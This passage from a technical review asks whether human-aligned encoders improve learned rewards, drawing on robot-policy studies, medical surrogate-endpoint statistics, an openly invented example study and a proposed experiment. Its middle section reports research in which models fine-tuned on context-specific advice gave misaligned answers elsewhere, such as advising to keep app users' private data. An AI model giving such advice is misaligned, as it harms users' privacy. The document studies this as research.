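| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The user's own labels | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Matching, encoder trained on task progress | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Matching, MVP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
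| Matching, R3M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

RAPL averaged 67% over the three tasks, while direct prediction from the same 20 rankings averaged 27%. With 45 trials each, that gap is too large to be due to chance in the trials. The gap between RAPL and direct prediction from 60 rankings (50%) is less certain. Its *p*-value is about 0.1, which doesn't account for any chance variation in training the policies. RAPL matched the policy trained on 100 hand-labelled rankings, though it did worse on the fork task.

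There is good evidence that RAPL saves human effort, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took the researchers about a day. In simulation, its success rate on the grouping task fell only from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. But neither the simulated nor the real-robot comparison shows that human-like features produce the saving. RAPL also builds its reward by matching videos to a preferred example, and the saving could come from that instead.

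### Six checkpoints of one robot policy

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, measured a representation before trying to repair it. They studied π₀, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It learns by copying demonstrations, so the study involves no learned reward.

The alignment measure also uses no human judgments. It compares the policy's internal vectors with a separate text encoder's vectors for the instructions, and measures how often vectors are matched to their correct partners on tasks that weren't used to fit the comparison. The score was 62.74% before fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It dropped sharply early in fine-tuning, partly recovered, and then declined again.

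Xu and colleagues saved the policy every 5,000 steps up to 30,000 and tested the six versions on LIBERO-Pro, which changes the wording, objects, positions, surroundings and tasks. Success on LIBERO-Pro rose and then fell, and its rank correlation with alignment was 0.943. Success on the familiar tasks rose almost throughout, so it would have been a poor way to pick the version that did best on LIBERO-Pro.

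With six items, a rank correlation of 0.943 means that the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbouring ranks. If the versions were independent, two unrelated measures would agree at least this well one time in 120 (6 of 720 possible orderings). But each version continues training from the last, so both measures change gradually. A policy might first acquire useful skills and later overfit to the demonstrations, and any measure that rises and falls with those stages would correlate with success after a shift.

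The shared shape alone makes a high correlation much less surprising. Six values can be ordered in 32 ways that rise to a single peak and then fall, counting those that only rise or only fall. If two unrelated measures each followed one of these orders at random, their correlation would reach 0.943 one time in eight, and more often if both tended to peak in the middle of a run. A useful test would compare policies from many runs, all after the same number of steps.

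Xu and colleagues also compared individual attempts by the final version, which removes the time trend. Successful attempts had higher alignment than failed ones. But easy tasks could raise both alignment and success, and once an attempt starts to fail, the arm encounters unfamiliar scenes, which may disturb the policy's vectors.

They then added a loss that pulls the policy's vectors toward the text encoding of the correct instruction. The loss acts on only one part of each vector's information, leaving another part free for the details of movement. The targets came from a different encoder than the one used in the earlier measurement. In the table below, SpatialVLA and GR00T N1.6 are two other robot policies, and SimplerEnv is a simulator for testing policies trained on real-robot data.

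| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π₀ | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| LIBERO-Pro, π₀ | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| SimplerEnv, π₀ | 36.1% | 43.8% |
| SimplerEnv, SpatialVLA | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| SimplerEnv, GR00T N1.6 | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Real robot, four familiar kinds of task, π₀ | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Real robot, familiar fruit task, π₀ | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Real robot, fruit task with five kinds of change, π₀ | 49.5% | 71.0% |

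The LIBERO and SimplerEnv figures average three training runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.9 points. These figures are far better evidence than the six checkpoints because they compare policies trained with and without the extra loss. They also suggest that anchoring helps with much more than distribution shift, since success on the fruit task rose by 21.5 points under changed conditions and by 17.5 points under familiar ones.

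One control tested whether the extra loss would help without an outside encoder by grouping the policy's vectors by task. This improved success somewhat, but much less than the full method did. Text encoders trained alongside images or video were better targets than one trained on language alone. The content of the target therefore matters, but it's less clear that restored alignment is what helped. The evidence that anchoring restored alignment is a plot of vectors clustering by task, not the retrieval score used for the six checkpoints.

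Even if the result is correct, it provides little evidence about learned rewards, because the instruction gives this policy its goal, while a reward head has to infer the goal from preferences.

### Making two contexts less alike

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) test representation as a cause more directly, using language models. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, they fine-tuned four small models on advice that is good in one setting and bad in another. For example, they trained the models to recommend keeping research data, then asked them about app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers, as judged by another language model, rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. After training on advice about selecting farm animals by sex, the share on questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

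Bakman and colleagues propose that the behaviour spreads because the models represent the two kinds of question similarly. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector *h* by a matrix *W*. A training step on *h* changes *W* by an amount proportional to *h*ᵀ*g*, where *g* is the direction the output needs to move. The output for another question *h*′ then moves by an amount proportional to (*h*′ · *h*)*g*. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the output for *h*′ moves 80% as far as the output for *h*. If the similarity is 0.2, it moves 20% as far. Similarly, in a linear reward head, feedback about one outcome changes the reward of other outcomes in proportion to their similarity to it.

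To test this, the researchers averaged the original model's vectors for the evaluation questions, then subtracted a multiple of that average from the training questions' vectors at every layer during fine-tuning. Suppose a training question has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the evaluation average is (1, 0). Subtracting 0.8 times the average leaves (0, 0.6), and an update learned from that vector has no effect on questions whose vectors point along (1, 0).

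The subtraction substantially reduced misalignment in most combinations of model and topic. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well, with the loss falling from 3.99 to 1.32 instead of to 0.94, so part of the benefit could come from weaker learning. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning at a loss of 1.32 would check this, and subtracting a random vector of the same length would show whether the direction matters. Other evidence suggests that it does. The researchers computed the average change that fine-tuning made to the training questions' vectors. Adding this change to the evaluation questions' vectors in the original model made misaligned answers more common than adding a random vector did.

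The experiment supports the general idea behind human-aligned encoders, that what a model represents as similar affects how far learned behaviour spreads. But it collected no human similarity judgments, so it can't show whether the intervention moved the models toward or away from them. One training question was whether a wildlife survey should keep the background sounds in its recordings, and the matching evaluation question was much the same but about a smart-home service. People might well call those questions similar and still want different answers. If so, a model that copied human similarity judgments would be more likely to wrongly apply the training answer to the evaluation question.

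## Judging the metric across many interventions

Suppose a team fine-tunes an encoder on human answers, the encoder's agreement score rises by 10 points, and the reward fitted on it improves. This one success doesn't justify judging later methods by agreement alone, even though scoring an encoder takes minutes and testing a reward on robots can take weeks. The next method might raise agreement just as much and make the reward worse. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measures such as tumour shrinkage that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as survival.

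### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved both on that basis (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether such drugs save lives. Its doctors first found patients whose extra beats a drug suppressed, then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

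In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of 10 months (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), or roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The final counts, summarized in Journal Watch (1991), were 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. Every patient in the comparison had responded well to a drug at first, so the surrogate did not indicate the harm.

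In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) traces the paradox to three possible causes, each with a counterpart in encoders. One is that the treatment may do harm by another route, as when fine-tuning raises agreement but erases a difference that the reward depends on. Another is that the surrogate and the outcome may correlate only because of a common cause, such as training data.

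The third cause is that the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. The same can happen with encoders across pictures. Suppose 80% of the similarity questions concern animals and 20% concern kitchens, and fine-tuning raises agreement by 10 points on animals and lowers it by 10 on kitchens. The overall score rises by 6 points, but a reward for tidying kitchens could get worse.

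### Prentice's criteria

Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. The table gives the four criteria researchers use to check whether a measure meets this standard, where *Z* is the treatment, *S* is the surrogate, *T* is the true outcome and *f* is a probability distribution.

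| Criterion | In a drug trial | In an encoder experiment |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*S* given *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*) | the drug changes the surrogate | fine-tuning changes agreement |
| *f*(*T* given *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*) | the drug changes survival | fine-tuning changes reward generalization |
| *f*(*T* given *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*) | the surrogate is related to survival | agreement is related to reward generalization |
| *f*(*T* given *S* and *Z*) = *f*(*T* given *S*) | among patients with equal surrogate values, the drug makes no further difference | among encoders with equal agreement, fine-tuning makes no further difference |

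The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Agreement did not meet Prentice's standard when Muttenthaler and colleagues transformed CLIP in two ways. The two transformations raised agreement equally, but five-shot accuracy differed by 22 points between them. A test on agreement would have found no difference, so agreement is not a valid surrogate for five-shot accuracy in that model, and a reward could have the same problem.

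The criteria are hard to apply even in medicine. The second requires treatment to have a clear effect on the true outcome, but researchers who have shown that effect have little need for a surrogate. The fourth requires that treatment have no remaining effect after adjustment for the surrogate, and a small study can seem to confirm this because it fails to detect an effect that exists.

Other statisticians tried to avoid this by estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is 1 − βₛ/β. Buyse and colleagues reanalysed two ovarian cancer trials in which β was 0.149 and βₛ was −0.051, which gives a proportion explained of 134%.

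Common causes of the surrogate and the outcome are a further problem. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that adjusting for a surrogate isn't the same as holding it fixed by experiment, so a surrogate can meet the fourth criterion without causing the outcome. The trial reporting checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

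### From patients to trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed judging a surrogate across many trials. In trial *i*, let α*ᵢ* be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and β*ᵢ* its effect on the true outcome. In its simpler form, the trial-level association is

*R*²(trial) = cov(α, β)² / (var(α) var(β)),

the share of the variation in true effects that the effects on the surrogate account for. A separate figure, the individual-level *R*², measures how closely surrogate and outcome go together among patients after removing differences between trials and treatments.

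Buyse and colleagues accepted time until disease progression as a surrogate for survival in ovarian cancer, where the trial-level *R*² was 0.94 and the individual-level *R*² was 0.89. They rejected eyesight at 6 months as a surrogate for eyesight at 12 months in an eye disease, where the corresponding figures were 0.69 and 0.48.

The ovarian result is less certain than it looks. There were only four trials, so the researchers divided the larger ones by treatment centre to get 50 units, some with as few as two patients. If a centre's healthier patients get the new drug by chance, the drug will seem to improve both measures there, which inflates the association. A random-effects model, which separates such chance imbalances from real differences between units, gave a similar *R*² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

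A surrogate can predict how patients will fare without predicting how a drug will change their outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Those with no cancer left in the removed tissue had a hazard of relapse or death 56% lower than the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on how often the cancer vanished accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. Patients with milder disease may do well on both measures whatever drug they take, which would make the measures correlate among patients even if a drug's effect on one didn't predict its effect on the other. Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in one type of early breast cancer, where treatment effects on it accounted for 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

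Comparing existing encoders provides only individual-level evidence. Even if agreement correlated strongly with reward generalization across hundreds of unrelated encoders, changes in agreement might not predict changes in reward generalization.

An experimenter can copy an encoder and treat each copy differently, while a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. This makes it easier to check a condition that SPIRIT-Surrogate calls causal necessity, under which a treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. Under this condition, if fine-tuning doesn't change an encoder's agreement, it shouldn't change the rewards fitted on that encoder either.

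### Eight ways of changing an encoder

In an invented study, researchers try eight changes, each on several encoders. The figures are average differences from a matched control, in percentage points.

| Change to the encoder | Change in agreement | Change in reward accuracy after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training pictures | +6 | +2 |
| Captions in place of class labels | +8 | +5 |
| Heavier distortion of training pictures | −2 | −2 |
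| Longer training | +1 | +2 |
| Half the training pictures removed | −5 | −3 |
| Learning from a larger encoder | +4 | +2 |
| Fine-tuning on human answers, with a penalty for losing the original similarities | +14 | +3 |
| Fine-tuning on human answers, with no such penalty | +15 | −6 |

In the first six rows, the change in agreement predicts the change in reward accuracy well (*R*² = 0.89). The best-fit line has a slope of 0.57 points of reward accuracy per point of agreement and an intercept of −0.1 points, which is close to zero, as causal necessity requires.

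The forecast for a single new method is still rough. If agreement rises by 5 points, the line predicts a gain of 2.7 points, with a 95% prediction interval from −0.8 to 6.1. Agreement would have to rise by about 7 points for the interval to exclude zero. With only six interventions, the *R*² is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.99.

The last two rows do not fit the relation. The line predicts gains of 7.8 and 8.4 points, but the actual changes are +3 and −6, and *R*² across all eight rows is 0.01. A developer who validated the score on the first six changes and then used it to choose between the two kinds of fine-tuning would have picked the harmful one.

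### Why training on the score can break the relation

The first six changes affect agreement indirectly, through what the encoder learns about pictures, and better knowledge of pictures also helps the reward. Training on human answers can raise agreement in any way that lowers the loss, including by discarding details that the similarity questions never test. It also raises agreement by much more than the changes used to fit the line, so the forecast is an extrapolation.

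Choosing the variant with the highest score adds another error, because that score is partly luck. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an encoder in 20 ways, scores each variant on the same 200 triplets and keeps the winner. If the score's reliability among these variants is 0.57 and the winner leads the average by 6 points, its expected real lead is 0.57 × 6, or 3.4 points. Scoring the winner on new triplets would correct the estimate.

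In their 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues argue that the most important reason surrogates fail is probably that doctors act on them. A patient whose tumour doesn't respond gets stronger treatment, so patients given a drug with a low response rate can survive as long as those given a better one. Similarly, a developer who sees a low agreement score might collect extra preference comparisons for that encoder. Its final reward would then be about as good as a higher-scoring encoder's, and agreement would seem not to matter. A validation study should therefore fix the amount of feedback before anyone sees the scores.

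A surrogate can also stop working as treatments change. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, from a time when few treatments were available after the first one failed, effects on progression-free survival accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Encoder training also changes quickly. AligNet's fine-tuning had negligible or harmful effects on several ImageNet tests for the newer encoder SigLIP 2, so a relation established on older encoders would need to be checked again on newer ones.

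### A forecast tested on 392 trained models

The closest large example of testing a predictor across many interventions comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained language models toward 49 values, one at a time, and tested them on 66. They took the values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. For the main comparison, they trained four base models from two families toward each of the 49 values with two methods, producing 392 trained models. The methods were direct preference optimization on 4,000 preference pairs per value and supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example conversations.

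To measure the effects, Liu and colleagues used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and a language model scored how well each response followed a value. If the average score for a value is *a* before training and *a*′ after it, the effect is

(*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap and counts as 0.25, while a fall to 0.45 counts as −0.25.

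The predictor was the cosine similarity between the vectors for two values. With the best methods, which built the vectors from the models' internal activations when applying a value, similarity correlated at 0.45 with the observed effects, compared with 0.05 when a text encoder produced the vectors from written descriptions. Much of the improvement didn't require activations, however. The same text encoder predicted the effects far better when given examples of responses that followed or violated a value instead of its description, though still less well than the activations did.

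A symmetric measure can't predict these effects perfectly. Training for honesty may raise caution more than training for caution raises honesty, but the cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Liu and colleagues estimated a maximum correlation of 0.89 for a symmetric measure by averaging the effects in the two directions and correlating these averages with the original effects.

This ceiling probably makes 0.45 look further from the best achievable forecast than it is, because the averaged table already contains the effects it is meant to predict, including their measurement noise. If the effects in the two directions correlate at *r*, the ceiling is about √((1 + *r*)/2), so even a table of random numbers, which nobody could forecast, would have a ceiling of 0.71. A ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.58.

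Comparing the trained models with each other gives a better idea of what is predictable. When the training method was the same, the effects in one base model correlated with those in another at 0.87 to 0.94. When the method differed, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within the same base model. Part of the high agreement may come from the shared training data, or from values that almost any fine-tuning changes. But if encoders behave like these models, testing one fine-tuning method on many encoders would provide little evidence about other methods.

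The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. Each combination of model and method yields 3,185 pairs of different values, but they come from 49 trained models, so a peculiarity in one training run affects 65 pairs.

The predictor here is similarity inside the model rather than agreement with people. Liu and colleagues collected no human similarity judgments and fitted no reward head, so the 0.45 is not evidence that a human-aligned encoder gives better rewards. It does show that a measure taken before training can predict part of what training will do across many interventions, which agreement with people would also have to do.

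### Targets with several values

Developers usually train a model toward several values at once. Liu and colleagues predicted that a model would hold to them more firmly if the values were similar. They defined the coherence of a set of target values as the average cosine similarity between pairs, so three values with pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would have a coherence of 0.4.

They trained one model, Qwen-3-8B, on 64 targets of six values each. To test robustness, they inserted a reply that violated the target into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. They defined robustness as the share of responses that still followed the target after this, among those that had followed it before. Robustness had a rank correlation of 0.43 with coherence computed from activations (*p* = 0.0005) and 0.12 with coherence computed from descriptions (*p*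 = 0.37). Two other ways of measuring robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 for activations and about 0.1 for descriptions.

This is fairly good evidence that coherence predicts robustness in this model, but the comparison favours activation-based coherence. The researchers chose targets to span a wide range of activation-based coherence, which usually raises a correlation, but didn't do the same for description-based coherence. The correlation of 0.43 would probably be lower among randomly chosen targets, most of which have middling coherence.

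Coherence may not be the cause either. Each value appears in about eight targets on average, and coherent targets may contain more values that are easy to defend under pressure. Liu and colleagues could check this by predicting a target's robustness from that of its six values when trained separately, then testing whether coherence improves the prediction.

### A worked study plan

One study could test all three claims and the surrogate question. Researchers would start with 34 pretrained image encoders, each from a different model family, and make two copies of each. They would fine-tune one copy on human answers to odd-one-out questions and the other on another model's answers to the same questions, with the same loss, number of steps and random seed. The original encoder would be a third arm.

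The rewards should not all depend on what similarity questions usually capture. The goals could include putting mugs on a shelf, which depends on the kind of object, carrying a cup upright, which depends on pose, and keeping the arm away from a laptop, which depends on position. People give 200 comparisons for each goal, and every encoder gets the same comparisons and the same kind of reward head. The similarity judgments come from different people and pictures, so that the metric is kept separate from the reward results used to judge it.

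The test includes two shifts. One moves the robot to a new kitchen and changes the camera angle. The other breaks a correlation that held in the feedback, such as every mug being red. The main outcome is accuracy, averaged over the three goals, on 2,000 pairs in which the goal and the misleading cue conflict. The people who gave the feedback supply the right answers. The secondary outcomes are accuracy in the new kitchen and best-of-*N* selection with 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

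Before fitting any reward, the researchers publish the agreement score, the layer, the head's settings and the planned analysis. For each encoder, the main analysis subtracts the other-model arm's accuracy from the human arm's, then tests whether the average difference is zero. It includes every encoder, even those whose agreement did not rise, because dropping those afterward could remove the ones that fine-tuning damaged.

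If the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ, detecting an average gain of δ with 80% probability at the 0.05 level takes about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

encoders. With σ = 4 points and δ = 2 points, *n* is 31.4, and allowing for the fact that researchers must estimate σ from the same data raises it to 34. A gain of 1 point would take about 128.

A σ of 4 could arise from standard deviations of 3 points in the real gains, 2.2 from luck in fine-tuning and 1.45 from the finite test, since √(3² + 2.2² + 1.45²) is about 4. Fine-tuning each copy three times and averaging the results would reduce σ to about 3.6 and the number of encoders from 34 to 27. But that takes 81 runs per arm instead of 34, so adding encoders requires fewer runs if enough families are available. With two encoders per family and a correlation of 0.5 between gains within a family, the study would need about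 51 encoders.

The 34 original encoders also provide a weak test of the predictive and incremental claims. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between agreement and reward accuracy only if the true correlation were about 0.46 or higher.

Testing whether the score can serve as a surrogate requires more kinds of intervention. The researchers could apply each of 14 interventions to 10 encoders and pair each run with a control, for a total of 280 training runs. At least half the interventions should train on human judgments, using different losses and datasets, because developers want to use the score to judge those methods. Fourteen interventions give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 between the change in the score and the change in reward generalization. An observed *R*² of 0.85 would have a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.95.

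The analysis should first estimate each intervention's two effects and then relate them. A single model of all the data is more elegant but often can't be fitted. In simulations that Buyse and colleagues ran in 2000, fitting such a model succeeded on 82% of datasets with ten trials when the trials differed substantially, and on 44% when they differed less.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
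|---|---|---|
| Predictive | among the original encoders, agreement correlates with reward accuracy at 0.60 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.78) | the interval's upper end is below 0.3, which requires an observed correlation of about −0.04 or lower |
| Incremental | adding agreement to several varied accuracy tests reduces forecast errors for model families left out of the fitting | errors don't fall, and the margin of error excludes a useful reduction |
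| Causal | human answers beat another model's answers by 2 points (0.6 to 3.4), and agreement rises more in the human arm | agreement rises more in the human arm, but the gain is 0.3 points (−1.1 to 1.7), which excludes 2 points |
| Agreement can replace the reward test | *R*² across interventions is about 0.85 or higher, and the line also forecasts the effects of new fine-tuning methods | some methods raise agreement and lower reward accuracy, or fine-tuning follows a different line from other changes |

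Results that fall between these columns would leave a claim undecided. For example, a correlation of 0.25 among 34 encoders would have an interval from about −0.10 to 0.54, which is consistent with either no relation or a useful one.

The human arm might also win even though both kinds of fine-tuning raised agreement equally. That would support training on human answers but count against the score as a surrogate, because the answers would have helped in a way the score doesn't measure. If agreement didn't rise in either arm, the experiment wouldn't have tested the causal claim, and the researchers would need a better way of changing the encoder.
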